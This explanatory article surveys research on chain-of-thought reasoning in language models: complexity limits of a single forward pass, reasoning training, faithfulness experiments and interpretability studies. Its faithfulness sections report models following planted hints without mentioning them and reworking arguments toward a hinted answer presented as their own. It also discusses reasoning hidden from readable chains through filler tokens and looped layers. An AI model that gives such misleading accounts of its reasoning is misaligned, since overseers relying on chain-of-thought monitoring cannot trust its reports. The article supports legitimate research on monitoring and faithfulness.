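In one pass, following the ball swap by swap could take a layer for each swap. The network can use fewer layers by combining neighbouring swaps before tracking the ball. Swaps 1 and 2 together move whatever is in position 1 to position 2, position 2 to 4, and position 4 to 1. The network can summarise all four pairs of swaps at the same time, then combine the four summaries into two, and the two into one. Swaps 1 to 4 move the ball from position 1 to 5, and swaps 5 to 8 move it from 5 to its final position, 4. This takes three rounds for eight swaps, and each doubling of the number of swaps adds a round, so 1,024 swaps need 10 rounds and about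 a million need 20. A network with a fixed number of layers can complete only so many rounds, so this method fails beyond some number of swaps.

He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, measured how many steps small transformers can track without writing them out. They trained the networks to work out the combined effect of a series of rearrangements of five objects, with 60 possible answers. Without a chain of thought, a two-layer network kept track of about 8 rearrangements, a four-layer network about 30, and an eight-layer network about 110. These networks had received the correct running result at every position during training, so a lack of feedback doesn't explain the limit. Four-layer networks that wrote down the running result after each rearrangement got every sequence right, up to the longest tested, 128. When the researchers replaced the written results with filler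 or random tokens, accuracy fell to between 1.5 and 1.9 percent, about the 1.7 percent expected from guessing.

Some long problems have a shortcut. To find out whether a light is on after 1,000 presses of its switch, a network can count the presses and check whether the total is odd, because their order doesn't matter. The order does matter with cups, and mathematicians know a shallow method for three or four cups but not for five. Networks can also fail to learn shortcuts that exist. On one of He and colleagues' easier tasks, a shallow method could answer every question, but the networks trained without a chain reached only 25 percent accuracy.

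### What the theorems establish

Computer scientists describe the limit in terms of circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output, which is the number of operations it performs in sequence. In the three classes below, the number of gates can grow as a fixed power of the input length n, such as n².

| Class | Gates | Depth | What it can do |
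|---|---|---|---|
| AC⁰ | AND, OR and NOT, with any number of inputs | Fixed | Add two long numbers, but not tell whether a string has an odd number of 1s |
| TC⁰ | The same, plus a gate that reports the majority of its inputs | Fixed | Count, multiply and sort |
| NC¹ | AND, OR and NOT, with at most two inputs | Grows as log n | Combine any number of rearrangements of five objects |

One forward pass of a transformer falls within TC⁰ if its numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the input length, and within AC⁰ if the precision is fixed. Combining swaps in pairs is an NC¹ method. In the 1980s the computer scientist David Barrington proved that every problem in NC¹ can be translated into a problem about a sequence of rearrangements of five objects. If one pass could handle such sequences at every length, TC⁰ and NC¹ would be equal, which most researchers believe is false.

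Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much a chain adds, depending on its length. They wrote CoT(t(n)) for the set of yes-or-no problems that some transformer can solve by writing t(n) tokens before its answer, and proved that

TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ SPACE(t(n) + log n)

The left half means that if a Turing machine, the standard simple model of a computer, can solve a problem in about t(n) steps, some transformer can solve it with about t(n) written tokens. The right half limits the gain, because a Turing machine with about t(n) + log n cells of memory can solve any problem that a transformer can solve with t(n) tokens.

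| Tokens written | For an input of 1,000 tokens | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | 10 | Little or nothing more |
| About n | 1,000 | Anything that needs a fixed number of states, such as the ball's five positions |
| Any fixed power of n, such as n² | 1,000,000 | Exactly the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time |

The left half assumes a slightly unusual transformer with idealised attention, where each part spreads its weight equally over some tokens and ignores the rest. A token can't attend to itself, and each layer can choose which of its numbers to rescale. The right half doesn't need these assumptions. Merrill and Sabharwal also note that running a large model for a million passes is probably impractical.

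The hard part of their proof is getting the transformer to find what the machine last wrote in a given cell. To do this, the transformer compares counts, but attention supplies them only as averages, so a count of 3 appears as 3/10 after ten tokens and as 3/20 after twenty. Merrill and Sabharwal keep a second number beside each average, 1/10 in the first case and 1/20 in the second. The pairs (0.3, 0.1) and (0.15, 0.05) have the same ratio, so the rescaling that transformers already do makes them identical.

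Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved a similar result for transformers with fixed precision. In their construction, each written token is the output of one gate. Take a circuit that should output 1 when its first input is 0 and its second is 1. The model writes the output of a NOT gate on the first input, then reads it back together with the second input and writes the output of an AND gate. With T tokens a transformer can therefore imitate any circuit of T gates, no matter how deep it is. Written this way,

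SIZE[T(n)] ⊆ CoT[T(n)]

where SIZE[T(n)] is the set of problems that circuits with about T(n) gates can solve. Very short chains add no power, because a wide circuit could try every possible chain at once. Ten yes-or-no tokens have only 1,024 combinations, but a thousand such tokens have far too many. Merrill and Sabharwal also mention an earlier result by Feng and colleagues, who showed in 2023 that a chain lets transformers solve an arithmetic problem that they probably can't solve without one.

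Writing out steps provably adds power when precision is fixed, which is how real computers store numbers. No AC⁰ circuit can tell whether a long string has an odd number of 1s, but a transformer with a chain can. When precision grows with the input, the gain depends on the unproved assumption that TC⁰ and NC¹ are different. In January 2026, *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* called whether they differ a fundamental open problem, and He and colleagues still listed it as open in September.

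That autumn, AI systems proved several famous results in the same field. In November, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson reviewed the latest of them in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026). He discusses a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP, and a proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, but no proof that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. Aaronson recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that the exponent was 2, so expert opinion is not a safe substitute for a proof.

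The theorems concern what happens as inputs grow, since at any single length a large enough circuit could store all the answers. So they can't show that a particular model will fail on eight swaps. They also show only that some transformer could use a chain well, not that training will produce one.

### From prompting to training

Researchers first got models to write chains of thought by prompting them. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues put worked solutions in the prompt, and the model wrote its own steps in the same style. Takeshi Kojima and colleagues found that the instruction "let's think step by step" could be enough to get a model to write steps. Other researchers found that worked solutions containing mistakes also helped, which suggested that the form of the steps mattered at least as much as their content. But when Wei's team had a model write a row of dots instead of steps, it did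 no better than when answering directly.

Li and colleagues think that the steps help because they allow more operations in sequence, and that dots don't help because they don't carry results forward. They tested this on transformers trained from scratch to combine rearrangements of five objects. One set of networks learned to write each running result and read it back. Another set learned to predict the same running results but couldn't read them back. Both sets received the same information about the method, but only the first set solved the task. Without a chain, accuracy mostly stayed near 20 percent, the rate expected from guessing among five positions.

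Prompting depends on what a model has already learned from its training text. Developers of reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 (2025) instead reward the model for chains of steps that succeed. In DeepSeek's method, GRPO, the model tries the same problem several times, and the training program compares each attempt's score with the group average. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and two of eight attempts are right, the average is 0.25. The program then adjusts the weights to make the two right attempts more likely and the other six less likely. Nobody has to specify the steps, and a useful habit such as checking a sum can become more common because attempts that include it succeed more often.

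Rewarding answers doesn't remove the limit on a single pass. He and colleagues trained their small networks on the five-object task with a chain, then with GRPO or one of two similar methods, rewarding only the final answer. The networks got 71 to 80 percent of sequences of 32 right with their chains, and 1.4 to 1.9 percent when the researchers replaced the chains. (Whether a chain is faithful is a separate question, because a model could need its chain and still describe its reasoning misleadingly.)

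Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, attributes most of the progress in AI reasoning between 2024 and 2026 to chains of thought. Developers are now also making each pass through the network deeper. OpenAI's Astra model, released in September 2026, reportedly uses recurrent depth, running some of its layers more than once before producing a token. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*, explains that this makes a model cheaper to run but leaves part of its reasoning out of the text people can read. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that Astra's computational depth is within a factor of two of that of GPT-4, released in 2023. If so, Astra still has to write down much of its reasoning.

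The theorems still apply if a network loops its layers a fixed number of times. Looping eight times gives it more rounds for combining swaps, but a long enough sequence will still need more rounds than the network has. If the number of loops grows with the size of the problem, the loops can replace a chain of written steps.

### Which questions gain from written steps

Writing out steps should help most when later steps depend on earlier ones, as in solving an equation but not in recalling a capital city. *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (Yang, Gao and Wu, 2026) compared the two kinds of question across 15 open models. Each model answered the multiple-choice questions of MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, once immediately and once after writing out its reasoning. The table shows the average gain from written reasoning across the models, in percentage points.

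| Subject | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | +19.0 |
| Physics | +11.5 |
| Chemistry | +8.6 |
| Computer science | +4.4 |
| Economics and business | +2.3 |
| Philosophy | +1.8 |
| Biology and medicine | +0.5 |
| Law | −0.9 |
| History | −1.4 |
| Political science | −3.0 |

The average hides changes in both directions, since a model may correct a wrong first answer or abandon a right one. Yang and colleagues split the gain δ accordingly:

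δ = r_c × (share wrong at first) − r_o × (share right at first)

Here r_c is the proportion of wrong answers that the model corrects, and r_o is the proportion of right answers that it spoils. Microsoft's Phi 14B got 78.1 percent right when it answered immediately. With reasoning, it corrected 46.7 percent of its mistakes, a gain of 10.2 points, and spoiled 5.4 percent of its right answers, a loss of 4.2, which raised its score by 6.0 points to 84.1 percent. The much smaller Qwen 1.5B started at 53.9 percent. It corrected 29.9 percent of its mistakes but spoiled 32.8 percent of its right answers, so reasoning lowered its score by 3.9 points. Larger models gained mainly by spoiling fewer right answers.

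Yang and colleagues suggest that models fail at history or politics questions because they lack a fact that reasoning can't supply. Whether writing out steps helps may depend on training as well as on the subject. QwQ 32B, a reasoning model, gained 10.5 points in law and 4.1 in history, while the ordinary Qwen 32B lost about 2 in each.

The study treats an immediate answer as knowledge retrieval and any change after writing out steps as reasoning adjustment, which is close to the default-interventionist model of human thinking. But a forward pass can do some reasoning, as it did in the small networks that followed 30 rearrangements, so some of what the study credits to knowledge may be quick calculation. Writing out steps can also help a model recall a fact it missed at first, which the study would credit to reasoning.

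He and colleagues let models finish their chains of thought, then replaced the chains with filler before the models answered. Four open reasoning models lost 52 to 60 points on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, but still solved between 13 and 33 percent. The largest model solved the most without its chain, but larger models didn't depend on their chains any less.

Without a chain, a model can fail even when it has enough layers, because it never learned to use them for the task. Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters tried a version of the five-object task in words, about an object that turns through a series of rotations. Without a chain, they did little better than guessing after only four rotations, although a two-layer network trained on the task could follow eight. Even with its full chain, Qwen3-32B got only 62 percent right after four rotations and 29 percent after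 eight, so writing out the steps doesn't guarantee that a model gets each one right.

### Is a chain of thought a working memory?

Evans and Stanovich define Type 2 processing by its use of working memory and cognitive decoupling. A chain of thought has some of the properties of each.

| | People | A language model with a chain |
|---|---|---|
| Where results are held | In the mind, or on paper | In the written text |
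| Capacity | A few items | Thousands of tokens |
| Loss | Items fade or get displaced | Text stays until something removes it |
| Revision | A new item can replace an old one | The model adds a correction, and the mistake stays in view |
| What happens without it | Harder problems suffer, easier ones often don't | The same, with a collapse to guessing on some tasks |
| Suppositions | People can keep them apart from beliefs | The words "suppose that" mark them, and the model has to respect the mark |

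A chain of thought is more like paper than working memory because it can hold so much. In a shell game, a model can write out the position of every cup after every swap, while a person working mentally would have to track just the ball.

Filling a model's chain of thought with meaningless tokens is much like having people hold dot patterns in memory while they solve problems, as Bago and De Neys did. People often still answered correctly, and models may likewise have some answers to competition problems ready without a chain. Models don't have the intermediate results of a long series of rearrangements ready, and without a chain their accuracy on those problems falls to chance.

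Decoupling is harder to get from written text. A model can write down the supposition that nothing nutritional is cheap, but what it learned about lentils is still in its weights, which affect every later token. This may be why written steps reduced Qwen2.5-32B's belief bias without removing it.

### A second system made out of the first

If a chain of thought is a series of forward passes, and a forward pass resembles System 1, then a model has no separate System 2. One commentary on De Neys's article argues that people don't have one either, and that System 2 is a virtual system made up of things System 1 does.

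Long division shows how this could work. Few people know 952 ÷ 7 by heart, but many have learned a procedure for it. Seven goes into 9 once, leaving 2. Bringing down the 5 makes 25, which seven goes into three times, leaving 4. Bringing down the 2 makes 42, which seven goes into six times, so the answer is 136. A practised person solves each small step automatically, and writing down the remainder sets up the next one. System 1 also judges when the work is finished. The commentary suggests that all deliberate thinking is like this, except that people usually manipulate words and images in their heads instead of numerals on paper.

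This would explain why deliberation needs working memory, to hold the words and images, and why people can often report the steps. In De Neys's account, System 1 starts and stops deliberation, but here System 1 also produces it. The person in the commentary's example has no ready answer to 952 ÷ 7, so the commentary doesn't conclude that System 1 could always answer at once.

Applied to a language model, the view implies that System 2 would be the whole loop of passes and text, and no single pass would contain it. The model would still have to do what System 1 does in people: break a problem into parts that one pass can manage, get each part right, and notice when something has gone wrong. Qwen3-32B's trouble with eight rotations would then be a failure of System 2, even though the model wrote out its reasoning at length.

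A sceptic can describe the same loop as merely narrowing down the model's next prediction. Before writing any steps, the model might give the bat-and-ball answer "10 cents" a probability of 60 percent and "5 cents" 30 percent. Once it has written 2x = 0.10, nearly all the probability moves to "5 cents", because texts that contain that line usually end that way. On this account the line only makes "5 cents" a more typical continuation, much as "bread and" makes "butter" likely, and doesn't give the model a reason for its answer.

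If the sceptic is right, written steps should help less on problems unlike those in the training text, and steps that only look right should help about as much as correct ones. Worked examples that contain mistakes do help, which fits the second prediction. The five-object experiments fit the sceptic's account badly. There are more than 10²²⁷ possible sequences of 128 rearrangements, so the networks can't have seen more than a tiny fraction of them, and they could only guess when random tokens replaced the running results. But these networks were trained on one narrow task, so their success is weak evidence of how a general language model uses its steps.

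A model whose written steps narrow its next prediction may also be calculating. If it has written that the ball is in position 3, and the next swap exchanges positions 3 and 4, it will put nearly all its probability on 4 whether it applies the swap correctly or has seen this exact pair of lines many times. We can't tell which from the probabilities alone, but changing the written 3 to a 5 should change the model's answer if it is using the written position.

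## Does the written reasoning produce the answer?

A model that writes its steps before its answer may still have chosen the answer first. The steps would then resemble a justification that a person makes up after deciding, which researchers call post-hoc reasoning. Even if every step were correct, the steps would not be evidence that the model had deliberated. This also matters for safety, because some researchers hope to catch bad intentions by reading a model's chain of thought.

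Researchers look for post-hoc reasoning in three ways. They plant a hint in a question and check whether the written steps mention it, change the steps and check whether the answer changes, or try to predict the answer from the network's internal activity before the steps are complete.

### Planted hints

Suppose a model answers B to a multiple-choice question. Someone then adds to the prompt that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C, and the model now answers C. If its written reasoning gives other grounds for C and never mentions the professor, it leaves out what changed the answer.

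*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes two earlier studies of this kind. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues found that suggested answers and similar cues shifted models' answers without appearing in their explanations. In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. The written reasoning tended to be longer when it left out the hint.

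Young gave 498 questions to 12 open-weight reasoning models, first without a hint and then with hints that pointed to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases the model switched to that answer. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether the written reasoning acknowledged the hint.

| What the hint claimed | Chains that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
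| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata lists this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

Rates of acknowledging the hints ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 percent across models. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent, almost twice what Chen's team had found, probably in part because Young's hints were more explicit and the judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgments. Judging the same chains a second way raised the overall average from 69.7 to 82.6 percent, so these rates are better for comparing models within a study than for measuring how honest chains of thought are in general. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) reports that reasoning models mention such cues significantly more often than ordinary models.

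Training can change how openly a model follows a planted hint. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (Dhoot, Hao and Roe, 2026) compared versions of the OLMo-3 model from successive stages of its training. After one stage, the model often worked out the right answer, noted that the hinted answer was different, and openly gave the hinted answer anyway. After the next stage, it followed hints less often, but when it did, it tended to rework its argument until it reached the hinted answer and present the result as its own.

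*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that unfaithful reasoning also occurs without hints, on standard test questions. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two questions that should have opposite answers, and supports it with a different argument each time.

A model can follow a hint that names an answer without any calculation. Dhoot and colleagues also tried hints that required calculation. One gave the answer as the remainder when X + D is divided by 4, with the letters numbered from A = 0. X is 23 and D is 3, so the total is 26 and the remainder is 2, which stands for C.

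All eleven models in the experiment sometimes followed simple hints without mentioning them. They did this 3 to 38 percentage points more often than they chose the same wrong answer with no hint, and GPT-5.5 had the largest gap. With hints that required a calculation, the gap fell to 5 points for GPT-5.5 and close to zero for most of the others. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many of these hints, but nearly always wrote out the calculation. This supports the argument by Emmons and colleagues (2025) that a model has to write out its reasoning when it can't do the work in one forward pass. But the experiment can't show whether the other models were unable to use the hints silently or were less inclined to follow them once they had to reason about them in writing.

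### Changing the steps

Hint experiments show what a chain leaves out. To find out whether the steps it does contain affect the answer, researchers alter them.

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked an Anthropic model what percentage of a population owns at least four televisions, given that 30 percent own a television and 24 percent of those owners have at least four. The model multiplied 0.24 by 0.3 and correctly chose 7.2 percent. The researchers then changed 24 to 20 in the written steps and let the model continue. It calculated 6 percent, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67 percent, so the written number had affected its answer.

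They also cut chains short and reworded them. Rewording hardly changed accuracy, so the steps' benefit didn't come from information hidden in the exact phrasing. Steps that affect the answer don't always improve it. On LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, the steps changed the model's answers more than on six of the other seven tests, but accuracy rose only from 42 to 43 percent.

In a similar experiment, Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, changed one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. The model could follow the error to a wrong answer, correct it openly, or carry on as if it weren't there. Only the first outcome is easy to identify. A classifier model sorted the other cases, and the share it counted as ignoring the error ranged from 4 to 89 percent depending on how its instructions were worded. If the answer stays the same after an error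 is planted, that doesn't show that the written steps had no effect, since someone reasoning carefully would also catch the error.

A model can be influenced by written reasoning that it doesn't need. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, asked five small models whether statements about history contained anachronisms. Removing the models' written reasoning rarely changed an answer, but replacing it with a misleading argument changed more than half of the answers.

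Researchers also replace the written steps with dots to test whether a model benefits from extra tokens that carry no information. Lanham and colleagues found no benefit in 2023. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman found one in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), after training a small network to tell whether any three numbers in a list add up to 00 when each column is added separately and carries are ignored. In the list 01, 10, 73 and 27, the last three do, because 1 + 7 + 2 = 10 and 0 + 3 + 7 = 10, and both totals end in 0.

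The network solved every puzzle with dots before the answer but failed without them, even after five times as many training steps. At each dot, it can add up a different pair of numbers, because no pair depends on another. Dots therefore let a network do more work in parallel, while written steps also let it build one result on another. The network learned to use the dots only after training on chains of reasoning that listed the pairs separately.

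Some large models now benefit from filler, such as dots, between the question and the answer, without special training. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, gave models equations such as ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21 and asked for 3da − 79. Here da is 81 and the answer is 164. Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on these problems from 31 to 61 percent, but by only 3 points on questions that required it to recall two numbers and add them.

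A reader would learn nothing from the dots, but the researchers recovered intermediate values such as 81 from the network's activity in 82 to 94 percent of cases. A model might use ordinary sentences as filler in the same way, and reach its answer by steps other than the ones it writes down.

### Predicting the answer early

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read information from a network's activity. Cox and colleagues used probes to predict a model's final answer just before it began writing its reasoning steps. On most tasks the predictions scored above 0.9, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

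A probe that predicts the model's answer doesn't show that the model has settled on it, because the probe may be picking up features of the question. The researchers therefore pushed the network's activity in the direction that the probe associated with the other answer. On a question about Lionel Messi, a model that had answered correctly now gave the wrong answer and supported it by writing that Messi is a basketball player. Equally strong pushes in unrelated directions also changed some answers, but fewer. In a reasoning model, neither kind of push changed many answers.

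Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied two larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. On a multiple-choice question about the meaning of the term "New World Order", the probe gave DeepSeek-R1's eventual answer a probability above 90 percent from the start. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term, and it went through all four options three times while the probe's reading stayed the same.

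On a question about Python, the probe at first predicted an answer that was right for an older version. Partway through, the model wrote that the question specified Python 3, and the probe's prediction changed at about the same time. DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered or backtracked less than half as often in chains where the probe's confidence stayed high throughout. Phrases such as "Wait" are therefore some evidence of real uncertainty, although they didn't reliably coincide with changes in the probe's prediction.

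Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut reasoning chains off after each sentence and made the model answer at once. They left out questions that the model could answer correctly without any steps. The model's confidence usually jumped to its final level at a single sentence, which often came 13 to 23 percent of the way through the chain in Google's Gemma 4 and 43 to 68 percent in gpt-oss-20b.

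The researchers then changed a fifth of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's chains. When the changes came before the jump, the model kept its answer in 61 percent of runs, compared with 95 percent when they came after it. The steps before the jump therefore had a substantial effect on the answer, while the later ones, which often questioned or rechecked it, had little. But a check that finds no mistake leaves the answer as it was, so the small effect of these later steps doesn't prove that checking is useless.

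Some decisions form late in the reasoning. *Why2Speak* (2026) studied a model that can decline to act. For the first three-quarters of the model's reasoning, probes predicted its decision barely better than the text alone did, scoring 0.64 to 0.68. By the end, they scored 0.976. The study warns that a probe used this late may only be reading what the model has just written.

### Easy and hard questions

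Written steps matter more on harder questions, whichever way researchers measure it.

| Study | What it measured | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lanham and colleagues | How often the steps changed the answer | Under 10% (school science) | Over 60% (algebra) |
| Jia and Mu, Gemma 2 9B | How often the model followed a planted error | 3.9% (school mathematics) | 40.9% (hard reasoning tasks) |
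| Cox and colleagues | How well a probe predicted the answer before any steps | Above 0.99 (social norms) | 0.69 to 0.88 (logical deduction) |
| Boppana and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 | Mismatch between the probe's progress and the text's, where 0 is none | 0.417 (general knowledge) | 0.012 (graduate-level science) |

Jia and Mu's figure for the hard tasks is probably too high. Two people classified a random sample by hand and found that the model had followed the error in 24 percent of the hard cases, while the automatic method had counted 44 percent. The order of difficulty stayed the same.

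How hard a question is depends on the model. On seven of Lanham's eight tests, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after writing steps more often than one with 175 billion. Dhoot and colleagues asked models for the remainder when the product of two long numbers is divided by 4. Writing out steps raised GPT-5.5's accuracy by 44 to 56 points and Claude Opus 4.8's by at most 12. The same written calculation would therefore be better evidence of how GPT-5.5 reached its answer than of how Claude Opus 4.8 did.

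Scalena and colleagues found that the model's family affected when the answer settled more than difficulty did. In Jia and Mu's tests, a small reasoning model based on DeepSeek-R1 followed only 16.8 percent of the planted errors on the hard tasks, perhaps because its training had made it check its work.

### People do it too

People also give reasons that didn't produce their choices, as in Wason and Evans's card experiment. In a 1976 follow-up, Evans and Wason gave separate groups different solutions to the same reasoning problem, told each group that its solution was correct, and asked people to justify it. People tended to find reasons for whichever solution they were given, and were generally very confident in those reasons.

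*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviewed evidence that people may have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. People are sometimes unaware that something has influenced them, so their explanations can leave it out, just as a chain of thought can omit something that influenced the answer. Critics replied that the paper had not defined these processes. They also reanalysed one of the experiments it relied on, found clear evidence that people did have access, and suggested studying when people have it.

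The accuracy of people's reports of their thinking appears to depend partly on timing. When researchers compared ways of collecting these reports, those given after a task contained substantial forgetting or invention. Language models show a similar difference. In a rough keyword count, Young found that about 87.5 percent of the models' chains of thought referred to the hint, compared with about 28.6 percent of their final answers to the user.

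Researchers can test a model's account of its reasoning more directly than a person's, because they can edit a written step, for instance by inserting an error, and run the model again from that point. The step affected the answer if the answer changes. If it stays the same, the model may have caught the error, or it may have had the answer before it wrote anything.

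## Can a network reason before it writes anything?

If a model has its answer before it writes a word, a forward pass produced that answer. One pass can do several operations in a row, though circuit theory limits how many, so the usual comparison of a forward pass to System 1 doesn't show that it can only associate. The theory doesn't determine what a trained network does with those operations, so researchers look inside networks and interfere with them to find out.

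### Reading and altering a network's activity

A language model keeps a long list of numbers for each token it has processed. Each layer uses these lists and adds to them, and the model computes the next token from the final version. Within a layer, attention heads copy information from one token's list to another's, while neurons respond to patterns in a single list.

Researchers first read this activity, for example with a probe, and then alter it to check their reading. They may copy part of the activity from a run on one prompt into a run on another, or set the output of some neurons or heads to zero or to an average value. If the altered activity stood for "Texas", the answer should change in a way the researchers can predict.

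In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) trained a second network to imitate Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. This second network has 30 million units called features, which often respond to something recognisable, such as a place or a rhyme. They traced which features influenced which others, then suppressed or added the same features in Claude itself. They got a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are the successes, so they show that a mechanism exists but not how common it is.

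### A middle step that nobody wrote

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to make "Austin" more likely. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model's output changed to "Sacramento". The prompt still mentioned Dallas, so a direct association between Dallas and Austin can't explain the new answer. They did find that such an association operates alongside the two-step route through Texas.

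Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tested this more systematically on later Claude models. Their method translates a layer's activity into the words that activity makes the model more likely to say, immediately or later. Given a prompt about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the middle layers showed "spider", which was in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step prompts, such swaps produced the predicted answer 54 percent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

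Swapping the middle step, "spider", took effect about 17 percent earlier than swapping the answer, "8". If the "spider" swap changed the answer directly, because the pattern for "spider" already contains some "8", the two swaps should have worked at the same depth. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the values 21, 42 and 49 each became the leading word at successively later layers of Opus 4.5.

The model can also prepare for words it will write much later. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a rhyming second line that ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. Suppressing the "rabbit" feature there changed the wording that led up to the rhyme. Lindsey and colleagues then added features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, and in 70 percent of cases the new line ended in the added word. They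 found planned words in only about half the poems they studied, either because the model doesn't always plan or because their method missed some plans.

### How many steps fit in one pass?

Two-step questions are hard to use as a fair test of reasoning. A model asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born may answer "the United States" because her name often appears near that country's in its training text, without recalling that she was born in 1984. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, by Yang, Kassner and colleagues, leaves out questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in the training text. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes a stricter test, in which researchers taught models invented facts. The models failed to combine two invented facts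 but could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one.

Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, tested models on questions that combine real facts in unlikely ways. One question asks which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died. Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon. A three-step question asks for the state flower of the US state whose place in the order of joining the union matches Pushkin's age at death. Pushkin died at 37, the 37th state was Nebraska, and its flower is the goldenrod. The models had to answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning, and always giving the most likely answer would score under 5 percent.

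| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

None of these models did much better than chance on four-step questions. The scores for Claude and Gemini were measured with filler, a count from 1 to 300, added after the question. The filler raised Gemini's three-step score from 18 to 34 percent. Greenblatt couldn't switch Gemini's reasoning off, so he marked any response that came with reasoning as wrong, and there is a small chance that he missed some.

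OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reportedly loops some of its layers. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) reports that Astra answered every question in a test of up to ten lookups in a row without writing anything first, while GPT-5.5 answered 63 percent. The post also estimates that people would need 15 to 40 minutes for tasks that Astra gets right half the time without written reasoning. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) put the figure for GPT-5.5 at about 3 minutes.

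The estimate for Astra is rough. The model got nearly everything right on 10 of the 37 sets of tasks, so the researchers added ten imaginary sets of longer tasks and assumed it would fail them all. Without the imaginary sets, the estimate was two and a half hours. Astra's ability is also uneven. It solved only 31 percent of the sudoku puzzles and 15 percent of the KenKen puzzles, which combine a number grid with arithmetic.

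Models learn silent two-step recall late in training. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a test that asks for a birth year, given to models trained on up to a trillion tokens. Every model scored at least 99 percent when the answer took one step. When it took two, only the largest transformers, with 8 billion parameters, reached about 50 percent, and most models were close to guessing. Adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of the largest models' advantage.

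### Arithmetic by rules of thumb

The best evidence for a sceptical view comes from arithmetic. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examines how four open models, including Llama3-8B, answer prompts like "226 − 68 =". The researchers found the parts of the network that mattered by copying activity from one sum to another. In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons (1.5 percent) in each of 16 layers were enough for most correct answers.

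Most of these neurons follow a simple rule. One responds to subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180 and raises the probability of numbers in that range. Others respond to different patterns, such as an even first number. None of them computes 158. But if one rule favours results between 150 and 180, another favours numbers ending in 8, and a third favours numbers below 165, only 158 satisfies all three. The researchers call this collection of rules a "bag of heuristics".

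About the most important neurons, 91 percent fit recognisable types. Knocking out one type cut accuracy on the sums it applied to by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 percent, and cut it less on other sums. More rules applied to the sums the model got wrong than to those it got right, but they gave weaker support to the correct answer, so the errors didn't come from having too few rules.

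Nikankin and colleagues concluded that the models neither memorise sums nor carry out a proper algorithm. These models read a number such as 226 as a single token, which makes it hard to use the column-by-column method that children learn, so a model that reads digits separately might work differently.

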